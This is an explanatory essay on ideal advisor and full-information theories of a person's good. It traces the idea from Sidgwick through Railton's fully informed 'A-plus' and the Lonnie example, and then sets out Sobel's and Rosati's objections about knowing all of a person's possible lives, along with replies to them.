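# The ideal advisor as a model of a person's idealised values

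## What an ideal advisor is and why theories of value use one

In moral philosophy, an ideal advisor is an imagined, better informed and more rational version of a person, whose wishes for that person determine what is good for them or what they have reason to do. Philosophers adopted the device to reconcile two ideas, that a person's good has to do with what they care about and that people are often wrong about their own good. The *actual self* is the person as they are, with limited knowledge and imperfect reasoning. The *ideal self* is the same person after specified improvements. It serves as an ideal advisor when the person's good or reasons are defined by what it wants the actual self to do or want in the actual self's circumstances.

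The simplest theory that ties good to desire holds that a thing is good for a person if and only if the person wants it. An article by crazy88 and a co-author on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, gives a counterexample in which a thirsty person wants to drink from a glass that they think contains water but that actually contains bleach.

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar case in *Internal and external reasons* (1981). A man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him holds gin, when it holds petrol. If he learned the truth, he would lose his desire to drink what is in the bottle, which depends on his false belief, but he would still want gin. His mistake is to think that this bottle will satisfy that desire. Williams concludes that the man has no reason to drink the petrol, although he thinks he has one. So perhaps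 a theorist need only count *intrinsic desires* (desires for things for their own sake, not as means to something else).

That repair is not enough, because ignorance can affect intrinsic desires too. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, imagines a woman desperate to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and that the marriage would be unhappy. She may well want the marriage for its own sake. In Sobel's converse case, a person has no desire to taste pineapple but would love it on trying it. The missing desire does not prove that pineapple would do them no good. So a person's wanting something is neither sufficient nor necessary for it to be good for them.

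Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian moral philosopher, drew finer distinctions among cases of this kind in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He begins with a man who wants champagne that he knows will disagree with him. The man has all the facts, but the bad effects, "though fore-seen are not fore-felt", so predicting the hangover does not affect his desire as having it will. Other desires aim at what Sidgwick calls a "Dead Sea apple", something that proves disappointing in itself once the person gets it, whatever its side effects. Strength of desire is also a poor measure of value, even in well-informed people, because prudent people learn to damp their desire for things they cannot bring about, such as fine weather or perfect health, without thinking them any less good.

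Sidgwick therefore replaces the desired with the desirable, meaning what a person would desire, supposing they thought it attainable and had a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual, of what getting it would be like. That covers a single object, considered apart from its consequences. To define a person's good on the whole he needs something more elaborate, and one tempting shortcut fails. It will not do to say that people have acted for their good so long as they never come to regret it, because some conduct changes what people want. A man may sink into the life of "a contented pig" and die without a pang. Sidgwick's answer is to fix the point of view in the present: a man's future good on the whole is what he would *now* desire and seek if he accurately foresaw, and fully realised in imagination, the consequences of every line of conduct open to him. The pig's later contentment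 then has no vote. (The answer works only as well as the man's present desires do. If he is most of the way to the sty already, he makes the comparison with a pig's tastes.)

### The formula and its parts

Sidgwick's definition has a structure that most of its successors share:

> X is good for A in circumstances C if and only if A's ideal self would want A to have X in C.

On the parallel account of reasons, A has a reason to do X in C if and only if A's ideal self would want A to do X in C. A reason here is a *normative* reason, a consideration that counts in favour of an action whether or not it moves the person. In the bleach case, the ideal self knows what is in the glass and still cares about A's thirst and throat, so it wants A to leave the glass alone and go to the tap. It advises A rather than setting an example, because its wish concerns A, who does not know what it knows.

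Almost every term in the formula can be varied, most obviously the improvements. Sidgwick's improvements are foresight and vivid imagination. The economist John Harsanyi, whom crazy88 quotes, asked for all the relevant facts, the greatest possible care in reasoning, and a state of mind suited to rational choice. *On the limits of idealized values* also lists procedures that hardly resemble learning facts, such as a long process of argument or voting among representatives of different perspectives. Even "full information" is ambiguous. It usually means complete and vivid knowledge of oneself, one's circumstances and what one's options would be like. Norlin (1995), reviewing a critic of these theories, points out that it could mean everything there is to know about one's options or only everything that this particular person is capable of knowing, and that objections to the stronger reading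 may not apply to the weaker one. He also warns against assuming that more information brings agreement, since a theorist can hold that fully informed people would still want different things, each according to their own nature.

The ideal self's wish can be for A to perform one act, to have a certain desire, or to lead one whole life rather than another. The attitude need not be a desire; *On the limits of idealized values* also allows for judgements, endorsements, commitments and plans.

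Finally, theorists differ over what the formula is supposed to define. Sobel is mainly concerned with well-being, and he notes that a theory of well-being has to pick out some subset of the ideal self's wishes, though he concedes that nobody has found it easy to say which. A parent who would, with full knowledge, still give up a career to nurse a sick child has a reason to do it, but it would be odd to infer that the sacrifice is good for the parent. A theory of reasons can include all of the ideal self's wishes. Others have tried to define morality. In the symposium by Smith, Lewis and Johnston (1989), *Dispositional Theories of Value*, Michael Smith offers an account of moral rightness in this style, while David Lewis offers one of value in general. Smith regards the two as compatible, since a theory of what is right would draw on a theory of what is valuable.

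Smith's contribution also gives one of the clearest accounts of what such a definition is for. Judging an act right seems to be a matter of having a belief, but it also seems to bring some motivation to do the act. Motivation requires desire, and beliefs and desires are separate states with no necessary connection, so it is hard to see how one judgement could involve both. If the belief is about what one would favour under suitable conditions, and favouring is a kind of desiring, then the link between judgement and motivation is no longer puzzling. On Smith's view, someone who judges an act right but has no motivation to do it is irrational in a way that people can be when they are depressed or exhausted.

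### From Sidgwick to the ideal advisor

Sidgwick stated this theory but did not adopt it. He called his definition intelligible and admissible, and he saw the appeal of defining an ideal by actual or hypothetical facts alone, with no separate judgement of value. But he thought it closer to common sense to treat the calm desire for one's own good as having authority, and so to define that good as what one would desire if one's desires were in harmony with reason. Users of the device have disagreed ever since about whether the improvements that make an advisor ideal can be purely factual or must include some standard of reason.

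The *ideal observer* is another ancestor of the ideal advisor and is easily confused with it. The American philosopher Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that to call something right, or to apply any other ethical term to it, is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions. Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, cites Firth's remark that a plausible description of such an observer would be a partial description of God. The observer knows every non-ethical fact and can picture all of them. According to a summary on a website of the Swiss university EPFL, it is also disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, but otherwise normal. The idea goes back to the eighteenth century and Adam Smith's impartial spectator, an imagined third party with no connection to the people involved, through whose eyes we weigh our own interests against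 other people's.

The ideal advisor is an idealised version of oneself, whereas the ideal observer is a stranger. Suppose two sisters are each offered a job abroad on the same terms. Their ideal selves may give opposite advice without either being mistaken, because one sister loves company and the other loves quiet. Firth's formula refers to what *any* ideal observer would feel, so if two observers disagreed about a case, there would be no truth about it. This makes the observer a natural standard for moral right but a strange one for which job would suit whom. Ben-Moshe also objects that such a godlike figure is remote from human feeling, which makes it hard to say why its reactions should bind or move anybody. An advisor who shares one's own concerns seems less open to this objection, though idealisation may leave the advisor's concerns very different from one's own.

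Richard Brandt, an American philosopher who worked on both devices, came to define "good" in terms of desires that survive exposure to facts and logic. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, describes the procedure, which Brandt called "cognitive psychotherapy". The patient takes what the science of the day accepts, together with other publicly supported facts and the principles of logic, and pictures the relevant items repeatedly and vividly until they have had their effect on desire. It is rational for a person to want whatever they would want afterwards. None of these items is a value judgement, so the procedure does not presuppose what is good. Brandt's patient is also far from omniscient, and what it is rational for a person to want could presumably change as science changes.

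Williams does without an ideal person. In *Internal and external reasons* he starts from an agent's "subjective motivational set", which includes desires but also loyalties, projects, habits of evaluation and patterns of emotion, and he counts as a reason only what the agent could reach from that set by deliberating. Deliberation can correct false beliefs, as with the petrol, and it can let people imagine an outcome concretely enough to lose their desire for it or gain a new one. But it cannot produce a motive from nothing. In a story by Henry James, Owen Wingrave's family insist that he has a reason to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and no amount of clear thinking would lead him from his existing motives to enlist. His family are claiming that he has an "external" reason, one that would hold regardless of his motives,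 and Williams thinks it very plausible that all such claims are false. He accepts that a man who truly has no interest in his health has no internal reason to take the medicine he needs, provided that his indifference rests on no error and would survive deliberation. Williams doubts, though, that we are often in a position to know this about anyone.

Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, the reprint of his paper for the 1989 symposium, gives the most general statement of this family of theories. He defines a value as something we would be disposed, under ideal conditions, to value. He lists the questions this leaves open: what valuing is, what sort of thing can be a value, which conditions are ideal, who "we" are, and whether the equivalence holds necessarily or only contingently. If "we" means only the person whose good is in question, the theory is close to an ideal advisor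 theory. Lewis's theory does not quite imply that different things would have been valuable had we been differently disposed, but he admits that it comes uncomfortably close.

Rosati (1995) introduced the name "Ideal Advisor" in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* for views that Sidgwick had suggested and that John Rawls, Brandt and Peter Railton had developed, and she argued against them. As she describes these views, a fully informed version of a person considers what it would be like to live each of that person's possible lives and comes to want the actual person to pursue one of them, or any of several that tie.

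### Saying what value is and finding it out

Saying that something is good for a person if and only if their ideal self would want it does not settle whether the ideal self's wishes make it good. A reliable thermometer reads 20 degrees if and only if the room is at 20 degrees, but it does not make the room warm. An ideal self's wishes might likewise match a person's good merely because a well-informed self is good at detecting it. Those who use the advisor to say what value *is* hold that the wishes explain the good. Sobel says that the right desires ground a person's good and do not merely track it, and *On the limits of idealized values* includes this stronger claim in its formula by using the words "if and only if, and because". Kawall stresses the same point about the ideal observer. On a true ideal observer theory, acts are right because the observer would favour them, and the observer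 does not detect a rightness that was already there.

The two uses must meet different requirements. Anyone who defines value by the advisor must describe the improvements without mentioning value. It would be circular to say that the ideal self is the one who wants what is really good for A, a point Ben-Moshe makes about ideal observers. The definition must also give an acceptable answer in every possible case, however far-fetched, since one clear counterexample refutes it. But it doesn't require that we can ever know what the advisor would say. Rosati allows that an ideal advisor might supply a standard for comparing lives even if we could not use it to make our choices.

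For someone who wants to *find out* what is valuable, an advisor whose wishes nobody can estimate is useless, but an occasional wrong answer may be tolerable. Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal of coherent extrapolated volition is that a powerful AI should act on the wishes people would share if they knew more and thought better. The individual version of this proposal is treated by crazy88 and the co-author as a technique for learning what a person values with reasonable accuracy. They conclude that some objections that rule out a definition of value need not rule out this technique.

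### What could make an advisor social

The discussion so far has covered only one person and an improved copy of that person. Other people can be involved in three separate ways, any of which could be called "social".

A *social advisor* is an advisor whose being ideal depends on living among other ideal agents or on having certain desires about other agents. Smith (2020), in *The Modal Conception of Ideal Rational Agents*, places the ideal agent in a world that contains others like it, and treats this as part of what makes the agent ideal. Smith also argues there that ideal agents must want not to interfere with anyone's efforts to gain knowledge or satisfy their desires, and must want to help everyone develop and keep the abilities to do these things. Smith condenses these requirements into the principles of helping and not interfering in *The Ethics of Agency*. An argument that an ideal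 agent must live among others does not establish that it must care about them, or the reverse, because an agent could live among its equals without caring about them, or live alone and still wish others well.

The remaining possibility is that the advisor is someone other than the person advised, as Firth's observer is. Such an advisor need not be a social advisor, because it can be omniscient and disinterested without having ideal companions or wanting anything on their behalf.

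A *self-directed advisor*, which is not social in any of these ways, is the person's own ideal self, defined without reference to any other agent. It advises only from the person's own improved desires, but it need not be selfish. Williams insists that a person's motives can include concern for others, and the ideal self of a devoted friend will presumably want the friendship to go well for both friends. But the ideal self has that concern only because the actual self had it or would come to have it on learning more. If someone lacks such concern and no further fact would change that, their ideal self will lack it too, despite being just as well informed.

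## Railton's advisor: a fully informed version of oneself

In *Moral Realism* (1986), the American philosopher Peter Railton introduces an advisor who is a version of the person being advised. The advisor is one step in a longer argument meant to show that facts about value are natural facts, which we can investigate much like other facts about people and their surroundings. Railton uses the advisor only to explain non-moral value, meaning what is good or desirable for a particular person, and explains moral rightness separately, from a social point of view. He adopts a modest, instrumental conception of rationality, on which people have reason to do what advances their ends, but reason alone cannot tell them which ends to have. He therefore cannot make the advisor ideal by supposing that it has reasoned its way to the correct goals.

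Railton accepts that anyone who believes in facts about value must show that those facts help explain something. We believe in an external world, he says, because it explains why our sense experience is stable, coherent and shared with other people. It can explain this because it has two features, which he thinks facts about value must have too. The first is independence, which means that the facts hold whether or not we believe them, or even have good reason to. The second is feedback, which means that we can interact with the facts, and the interaction influences what we perceive, think and do. For example, plans based on a false picture of the world tend to fail, and the failures lead us to correct it. Railton needs something about a person's good that can provide similar feedback.

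### Constructing A-plus

Railton begins with *subjective interests*, which are a person's wants, conscious or unconscious, and compares them to tastes. Sugar tastes sweet to someone because of how that person is made, what sugar is like and the conditions in which they taste it. Wanting something likewise depends on facts about the person, the thing and the setting. Railton calls these underlying facts the *reduction basis* of the taste or the want. They are objective enough, but they do not yet establish what is good for the person, because the person's wants may reflect ignorance or confusion.

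To correct for this, Railton imagines giving an actual person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination. He also gives A full information about A's body, psychology, capacities, circumstances and history, including the laws of nature that apply to them. The result is A-plus, who has complete and vivid knowledge of themselves and their surroundings and never errs in choosing means to their ends. Railton adds no new ultimate goals, although so much information may well have changed what A-plus wants.

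We then ask A-plus what it would want A to want, or more generally to seek, if A-plus were to find itself in A's actual condition and circumstances. Asking what A-plus wants for itself wouldn't help, because A-plus presumably wants no more information (there is none left to get), while A may still gain from learning. A-plus can reply that, in A's place, it would want to want more knowledge.

The double wanting is essential. If A-plus simply took A's place and lost its extra knowledge on the way, it would want whatever A wants now, mistakes included. It has to form its wish while still fully informed, and the wish has to be about what to want in A's position. (The reprint of the paper, in Railton (2003), *Facts, Values, and Norms*, has "would want" in one sentence where the original has "would want to want". That blurs the point, and is presumably a slip.)

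Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller in a foreign country who feels miserable. His stomach is upset, he is homesick, and he craves something familiar, a tall glass of milk. He is also dehydrated, which people often cannot tell from how they feel. Milk is hard to digest, so it would upset his stomach further and worsen the dehydration. Lonnie-Plus, the fully informed version of Lonnie, knows all this. He also knows what will happen if the dehydration continues, and that plenty of clear fluids would soon make Lonnie feel better and even ease his homesickness, though he knows how unpleasant Lonnie would find them. Lonnie-Plus might therefore want himself to want clear liquids rather than milk if he were in Lonnie's place. Railton adds a weaker alternative, that Lonnie-Plus might want only to act in a way that would satisfy such a want. This presumably allows for the possibility that Lonnie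 drinks the clear liquids without ever wanting them.

Lonnie's distaste is one of the facts Lonnie-Plus considers, and it might have changed the advice if his illness had been milder.

On Railton's account, A-plus's views rank the things A might want from better to worse for A, so we can say that one of A's actual wants comes closer than another to what is best. Railton calls something *a* good for A if A-plus thinks it has a point in its favour, and *the* good for A if A-plus thinks it is best on balance. Roughly, he says, a person's good is "what he would want himself to seek if he knew what he were doing". Some things are in A's interest only because they serve another interest, as clear liquids serve Lonnie's health. Railton calls a thing *intrinsically* good for A when it is in A's interest without reference to any other interest of A's. He does not assume that everyone has the same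 intrinsic interests, though he expects people's interests to be similar to the extent that they and their situations are similar.

Railton also thinks his account preserves a suitable link with motivation. People who wonder whether something they want is really good for them usually suspect that they know too little, or that a few striking features have captivated them. Learning that their fully informed selves would want them to want it should ease the worry, and learning the opposite should make it worse, although the desire may survive. Railton admits this effect may be "merely psychological" and not required by reason. Critics have doubted whether it gives the advice enough authority.

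### What makes clear liquids good for Lonnie

Railton distinguishes Lonnie's *objectified* interest from his *objective* interest. His objectified interest is what Lonnie-Plus would want him to want. His objective interest is the interest he has because of facts about what dehydration is doing to him, which drinks he can get and what they would do, and what he likes now or could learn to like. These facts are the reduction basis of Lonnie-Plus's wish, and Railton holds that they, rather than the wish, make it true that clear liquids are in Lonnie's interest. For Railton, something is non-morally good for A (at a given time, since the facts can change) if and only if it would satisfy an objective interest of A's. The objective interest therefore explains the objectified one. Clear liquids would have the same effect on Lonnie even if nobody had ever thought of Lonnie-Plus, and Lonnie-Plus wants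 him to drink them because of that effect.

Railton clarifies the order of explanation by comparing it with radioactive decay. Suppose we ask someone how likely a sample of uranium is to decay at a certain rate. Their answer gives a subjective probability. Now suppose that the same person knows the laws of physics and all the relevant initial conditions, and gives the rational answer, one fifth. (Railton supposes this only for the comparison, because he doubts that there are rational degrees of belief independent of a person's goals.) The physical facts about the sample, together with the laws of quantum mechanics, give the event an objective probability of one fifth, and this explains why the well-informed person says one fifth, not the other way round.

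On this view, Lonnie-Plus works like the thermometer, registering Lonnie's interests without creating them. He does not register a further property of goodness that exists regardless of what Lonnie is like. Railton says the value is human value and exists only because humans do. The advisor is still important because Railton uses it to specify the reduction basis, which consists of the facts about A and A's circumstances that A-plus would draw on in reaching its view. Lonnie's shoe size is as objective a fact as his dehydration, but it is excluded because it would make no difference to what Lonnie-Plus wants for him.

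The distinction bears on an objection by the philosopher David Enoch, which Sobel discusses. Enoch argues that improving people's desires makes sense only if those desires track a truth that is independent of them, just as charging a watch's battery makes sense because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be right and we would have no such reason to charge it. Railton can accept much of this. He gives A-plus full information because uninformed people misjudge facts about their own bodies and minds, and those facts do not depend on A-plus's wishes. But he need not accept that a person's good is independent of what the person is like.

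Sobel, however, counts Railton among the philosophers who ground a person's good in informed desires, which is hard to reconcile with the comparison to uranium. He cites a different essay, *Facts and values* (1986, reprinted 2003), whose wording suits his reading better. There Railton again confines himself to non-moral goodness and proposes to "harden up values" so that they look less unlike facts. Loeb (1995) quotes the essay's definition, which says that a person's good *consists in* what they would want themselves to want, or to pursue, if they considered their present situation with full and vivid information about themselves and their circumstances, and without any cognitive error or lapse of instrumental rationality.

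The improvements are much the same as those that turn A into A-plus, and the definition also includes the double wanting. This double wanting separates both of Railton's versions from Brandt's, which Murphy (1999) quotes alongside the definition from *Facts and values*. Brandt's test concerns the desires the informed person has, whereas Railton asks which desires an informed person would want their actual self to have. But the shorter definition leaves out the reduction basis, and "consists in" suggests that the informed wish is what makes a thing good. The two essays are compatible if "what he would want himself to want" refers to the things wanted, such as clear liquids, and not to the wanting of them. The definition would then identify which things make up a person's good, and the reduction basis would explain why those things do. This is probably the better reading, given that Railton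 published both essays in the same year, though the definition alone does not settle it.

The reduction basis of an *intrinsic* interest is harder to identify. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, says Lonnie's case is easy because clear liquids are a means to health. Zhuang's own example is David, who is also miserable in a foreign country. He wants to turn on the radio, which has only boring news, and does not know that a music festival is taking place near his apartment. Suppose listening to music is good for David for its own sake. Zhuang argues that Railton cannot satisfactorily say which facts make it so. If the rest of us cannot tell what David-Plus would want, the account rests on an unexplained personal desire and may be circular. If the relevant fact is that David already loves music, then his good depends on his state of mind,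 and the account leaves out people who have never heard music but would love it. If the fact is that he would love music once he was fully informed, it is unclear why this should matter to David, who may feel nothing for music now.

Railton can answer some of Zhuang's objections. His definition does not require anyone to know what is in the reduction basis. He wants our interests to be independent of our *opinions* about them, but they can still depend on our psychology. He compares interests to weight, because our past choices affect both only through their actual results, and wanting to weigh less does not make anyone lighter. And because the reduction basis includes a person's ability to acquire new tastes, someone who has never heard music can already have an interest in it. Zhuang's objection that the basis of intrinsic interests is unclear is stronger. Railton explains in detail why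 clear liquids would help Lonnie, who is dehydrated, but he does not say which facts about Lonnie make Lonnie-Plus want him to be healthy.

### Learning what is good for oneself

To meet the feedback requirement, interests must influence what people come to want. Railton admits that it is unimpressive to explain what A would want if fully informed by citing A's interests, since this follows directly from the definition. He gives a better example with Tad, a traveller in the same state as Lonnie, who wants clear liquids and drinks them. Tad perks up while Lonnie stays listless. Railton explains the difference by saying that Tad's wants matched his interests better, whether by luck or because Tad knew how to treat dehydration. Acting on his wants cannot explain it, because both men did what they wanted. Tad's belief that his wants matched his interests is not enough either, because Lonnie could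 be just as sure that milk served his.

Common sense already contains explanations like this. In *Naturalism and prescriptivity*, Railton (1989) gives the example of someone who has fewer wild swings of enthusiasm and disappointment now that experience has taught them what is good for them.

He calls the process behind such learning the *wants/interests mechanism*, and illustrates it by continuing Lonnie's story. Lonnie drinks the milk and feels much worse. Still longing for something familiar, he notices a 7-Up sign and drinks two bottles. His mood improves within a few hours, and after drinking more that night he wakes up feeling much better. The next time he falls ill abroad, he is inclined to look for 7-Up or, if there is none, for a local lime soda or even the mineral water he used to scorn. After more such trips, he comes to want clear liquids when he feels ill and develops an aversion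 to milk. Trial and error have brought his wants closer to what Lonnie-Plus would recommend, even though he may never find out what was wrong with him and his faith in 7-Up may be pure superstition.

Railton's case for the mechanism is general and, by his own account, has a certain "breezy plausibility". He argues that wants move human beings more than instincts do, so the species would not have lasted if experience could not bring people's wants at least roughly into line with their essential needs. He compares this to the argument that human eyes should be able to detect things the size of our predators and prey. Both arguments support only rough reliability. Our wants can be very far from our interests at any given time, and Railton thinks that people quite often live out a normal life without recognising some of their most fundamental interests. Culture lets people learn from other people's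 lives, but it can also teach them to want what is bad for them.

The mechanism extends beyond bodily needs to any interest whose frustration, even indirectly, has unsatisfactory results for the person. Railton imagines a student who thinks he is cut out for mathematics, takes courses in both mathematics and philosophy, and comes to prefer philosophy, which suits him better. Railton says the mechanism is likely to be less reliable the more indirect the connection is. This limits what A can learn from feedback. For example, A-plus might want A to care about finishing a book that will find its readers only after A's death, but A will never feel the results.

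Railton derives some qualified predictions. People will ordinarily judge their own interests better than third parties do, and will improve as they gain experience and general knowledge. People with similar personal and social characteristics will tend to have similar values. Agreement about what is desirable will be greatest where people are most alike and where trial and error works well without specialised knowledge. Railton does not claim to know that these predictions are true, only that they accord with widely held views. They are not a severe test of his theory, since someone who identified a person's good with pleasure would make much the same predictions.

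A sceptic might object that interests don't explain Lonnie's recovery, because the facts in the reduction basis already do. Railton replies with the example of chemical valence, the capacity of atoms to combine in certain proportions. Valence can be reduced to atomic physics, and it still explains how chemicals combine. He accepts that valence belongs to a powerful theory and that interests so far do not, but he offers the wants/interests mechanism as a sign that such a theory of interests may be possible.

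He adds that explanations in terms of wants alone are superficial. World consumption of refined sugar grew rapidly once large-scale production became possible. People liked the taste, but that doesn't explain why sugar spread among people with such different traditional diets, why other cheap foods didn't spread as fast, or why consumption keeps rising where people know sugar is bad for them. The explanation has to include how sugar affects the human body and how production and consumption developed together. The example shows that wants need further explanation, but it gives less support to *interests* as that explanation, because people's wants here seem to have moved away from what is good for them.

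### How definite A-plus's wishes are

Railton put most of his doubts about A-plus in footnotes. In one, he worries that giving A so much information may disturb the psychology we are trying to measure. A-plus has desires of its own, about itself and about A, and may be unable to set them aside entirely when it considers what to want in A's place. Railton points out that measuring ordinary preferences raises the same problem, since asking people about their preferences tends to affect their answers. He concludes that we need a "perturbation theory", presumably an account of how the improvements distort desire. Without one, he thinks we should be cautious about attributing interests to people, but he does not conclude that there are no interests to measure. The comparison with uranium is weakest here, because learning everything about one's life may change the desires one is consulting, whereas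 learning physics does not change the sample.

Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, raises a related difficulty about how A-plus should get from its own desires to its wishes for A. If John wants his neighbour to clean their common path more often, his wish reflects his own goals rather than the neighbour's good. If A-plus wanted leisure for itself and hard work for A, we would infer that A-plus had a perverse desire to see A suffer, not that hard work was good for A. We cannot stipulate that A-plus is benevolent, because benevolence means aiming at someone's well-being, which the theory is meant to define. Nor can A-plus start with its own wishes and drop whatever A would not enjoy, such as an expensive wine that A could not appreciate. Shemmer says this rule already relies on the notions of pleasure and well-being.

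Railton's wording in *Moral Realism* partly answers this objection. He asks what A-plus would want to want if *it* were in A's position, so ordinary self-concern can replace benevolence. But this works only if A-plus can consider the matter from A's position, and Railton's footnote gives reason to doubt that it can.

A-plus might also find several different sets of wants equally appealing for someone in A's place. Railton sees no problem in this, since it would mean only that several alternatives were equally good for A. He is more concerned that there may be no definite answer at all, because the description of A-plus or the psychology of desire may leave too much open. (As Shemmer reports, Sobel and Rosati go further and argue that the very idea of a fully informed self is incoherent.)

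Railton sketches two answers to this worry, and admits that each depends on a big "if". One is to extrapolate from small changes of belief, since we seem to think there are fairly definite answers about how these would affect what someone wants. If Lonnie learned what milk would do to him, he would no longer want to act on his craving. A long enough series of small changes would turn A into A-plus, so perhaps we can extrapolate all the way, *if* the order of the changes makes no difference in the end. But the order might well matter. Someone who reads about a sport's injuries before trying it may never acquire the love of it that makes other players think the risk worthwhile, even if they all end up knowing the same facts.

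His other suggestion starts from the observation that beliefs and desires tend to vary together. People who want very different careers or ways of life usually have different beliefs, and as their beliefs become more alike, so do their desires. If the description of A-plus fixes everything it believes, it may largely fix what it wants. With a general theory of how beliefs and desires vary together, plus the facts about A, we could work out A's interests without essential reference to A-plus. That would justify the claim that the advisor only registers a person's interests. But desires may also influence beliefs. Earlier in the same paper, Railton argues that what it is rational for people to believe, given their experience, depends in part on what they desire.

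Even a perfectly definite A-plus could give repugnant advice. Railton accepts that some people might have objective interests in things we find wrong or repulsive, because they may need such things in order to flourish. He thinks it would be wishful thinking to deny this. He would rather say that what a cruel person wants is not *morally* good, or that what a philistine wants has no *aesthetic* value, than insist that such things could never be part of anyone's good. Many readers will still count it against a theory that it allows cruelty to be good for the cruel. Railton replies that he is talking only about what is good *for* someone, and that the fact that something is good for a cruel man does not imply that anyone else ought to let him have it.

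## Can one self know all of a person's possible lives?

Lonnie-Plus only has to compare two drinks, but an ideal self that judges which life would be best for a person has to compare lives that would make them into very different people, and has to know what each would be like from the inside. Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that this makes the whole approach "unworkable". He claims that a person has to experience some lives to evaluate them properly, and that experiencing one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. If both claims are true, the advisor needs first-hand knowledge of many lives, but gaining it for some may prevent the advisor from gaining it for others.

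### Reports and first-hand experience

The simplest way to inform the advisor would be to give it a full report on each life. A report on forty years in a convent could cover every prayer, meal and illness, and how the nun felt at each moment. Sobel doubts that this would be enough, because a person can learn things by living through something that no description conveys. Parents who read a lot about babies before having one often say they had no idea what it would be like.

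Gwern's essay *Against utilitarianism* lays out Sobel's argument and surveys the replies to it. In one reply, a 2006 doctoral thesis, Anton Tupa argues that an advisor could assess a life flawlessly from facts about it, without taking the point of view of the person living it. He doesn't see what knowing how something feels would add to the evaluation. Sidgwick's champagne drinker is a problem for this view because he knew about the hangover and wanted the champagne anyway. Tupa could answer that the man responded too weakly to what he knew, and that an ideal self would give every fact its due weight. But he would then have to say how much weight a hangover is due without relying on a standard of value, since the advisor was supposed to provide that standard.

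Suppose instead that the advisor learns by living the lives one after another, and remembers them all. One of a woman's possible lives might be on a remote island where nobody has heard of the rest of the world. An advisor that remembers Paris will find the island dull, or perhaps a relief, but the islander would find it neither. The advisor therefore isn't living the life it set out to assess, because it can't share the islander's ignorance while it remembers Paris. The order of the lives also matters, because the island would seem different after a life in prison than after a life in Paris.

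Sobel thinks the most plausible way round this is amnesia. The advisor forgets each life before starting the next, so that it can live on the island in ignorance of the others, and all its memories return at the end. But when it ranks the lives, it remembers the island alongside Paris, prison and a thousand others. Suddenly recalling a life from that viewpoint may be so unlike living it that the advisor still misjudges it. We could ask for a verdict at the end of each life, before the memories return, but then we would have a thousand verdicts, each from someone ignorant of the other lives.

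Sobel also thinks the procedure might drive the advisor insane. A theorist can stipulate that the advisor stays sane, but perhaps anyone similar enough to the actual person to speak for them would break down. In that case, nobody would fit the theorist's description of the advisor.

His remaining worry is that the advisor would hold ordinary life in contempt. Because it is used to perfect knowledge and reasoning, it might see the actual self's condition as we would see our own after severe brain damage, and conclude that the actual self would be better off dead. Death may sometimes be good for a person, but this verdict would reflect how far the actual self falls short of the ideal self, not how well the actual self's life is going.

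The objection that an ideal self would see the actual self's life as a loss compared with its own is weaker than the objections about knowledge. Psychologists find that people typically feel a loss about two to two and a half times as strongly as an equal gain, and judging outcomes as gains and losses leads them into inconsistent choices. An ideal self with consistent preferences would already have stopped judging outcomes by their distance from its own position. It would also know exactly how much the actual self enjoys ordinary pleasures such as breakfast. Still, a self that has understood everything might come to care about little except understanding, and correcting for loss aversion would not change that.

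Gwern dismisses the worries about madness and contempt as anthropomorphism, arguing that a sufficiently powerful mind need not have human failings. But the ideal self has to remain a version of a particular human being. Murphy quotes Sobel's remark that the limitations that full information removes play a fundamental role in shaping how we value things. A mind that could hold ten thousand lives without strain might judge them very well, but it would be hard to say why its preferences should count as Lonnie's.

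Gwern's main reply is that Sobel assumes an advisor who must never err, which is too much to ask of any method. If we could treat lives as computer programs, "is this life good?" would be a question about how a program behaves. Rice's theorem implies that no procedure can answer every such question. It generalises Alan Turing's proof that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Gwern points out that this argument would count against almost any moral theory, since an agent following one could face questions it cannot compute. Gwern therefore thinks we should let the advisor make mistakes, rather than conclude that Sobel was right.

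A commenter on Gwern's outline objects to Sobel more directly by imagining two people who each live for one day. Alice reads a good book, and Bob is beaten up by angry baboons. The commenter thinks we can surely judge that Alice had the better life. A reply in the same discussion is that anyone can tell that a program whose only instruction is "halt" will halt, but nobody thinks this refutes Turing's proof that no program can solve the halting problem for every case. Similarly, our ability to make easy comparisons between lives does not show that some self could make all of them.

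Letting the advisor make mistakes helps those who use it only to find out what is good for people, but not those who use it to *define* the good, because they have no other standard for its wishes to match. Sobel objects to this definition because there may be no such advisor.

Another of Gwern's commenters suggests directly studying the facts that Railton calls the reduction basis. We would study fun, intimacy, knowledge and autonomy, and whatever in human beings makes us respond to them. Once we had a good theory, we could "kick away the ladder" of informed selves. That may well be possible one day, but until then Railton still needs a coherent A-plus to pick those facts out.

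### The character needed to understand a life

The life of Sobel's islander is hard to know because she is ignorant. Rosati (1995), in the article that named the ideal advisor, argues that character raises a similar problem. She thinks that to know a life imaginatively, and not just intellectually, one must have the traits of the person who lives it.

Suppose a young man could become either an archivist or a politician, and that each career would shape his character. As a politician he would enjoy a day of knocking on strangers' doors, but as an archivist he would find it an ordeal. To know what the day would be like in each life, the advisor would need both the politician's appetite for company and the archivist's shyness, and it can't have both at once. Amnesia alone doesn't help, because a shy person who forgets everything about politics is still shy. The advisor would have to change character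 to experience each life, then remember both lives with whatever character it ended up with. So no single self can occupy what Rosati calls the "birds-eye point of view", from which it could take in the standpoints of all its possible lives.

Beaulieu's 1997 thesis, *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, defends full information against Rosati. According to Gwern's survey, Beaulieu argues that an advisor with enough memory could appreciate differing viewpoints. Ordinary experience gives this some support. Many adults can recall how much a school friendship mattered to them at thirteen, and good novelists portray people quite unlike themselves. But the advisor also has to rank the lives. An adult who remembers perfectly why the friendship seemed more important than anything else still has to decide, as an adult, how much it was worth. Similarly, understanding the archivist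 and the politician equally well does not give the advisor a third standard for comparing them.

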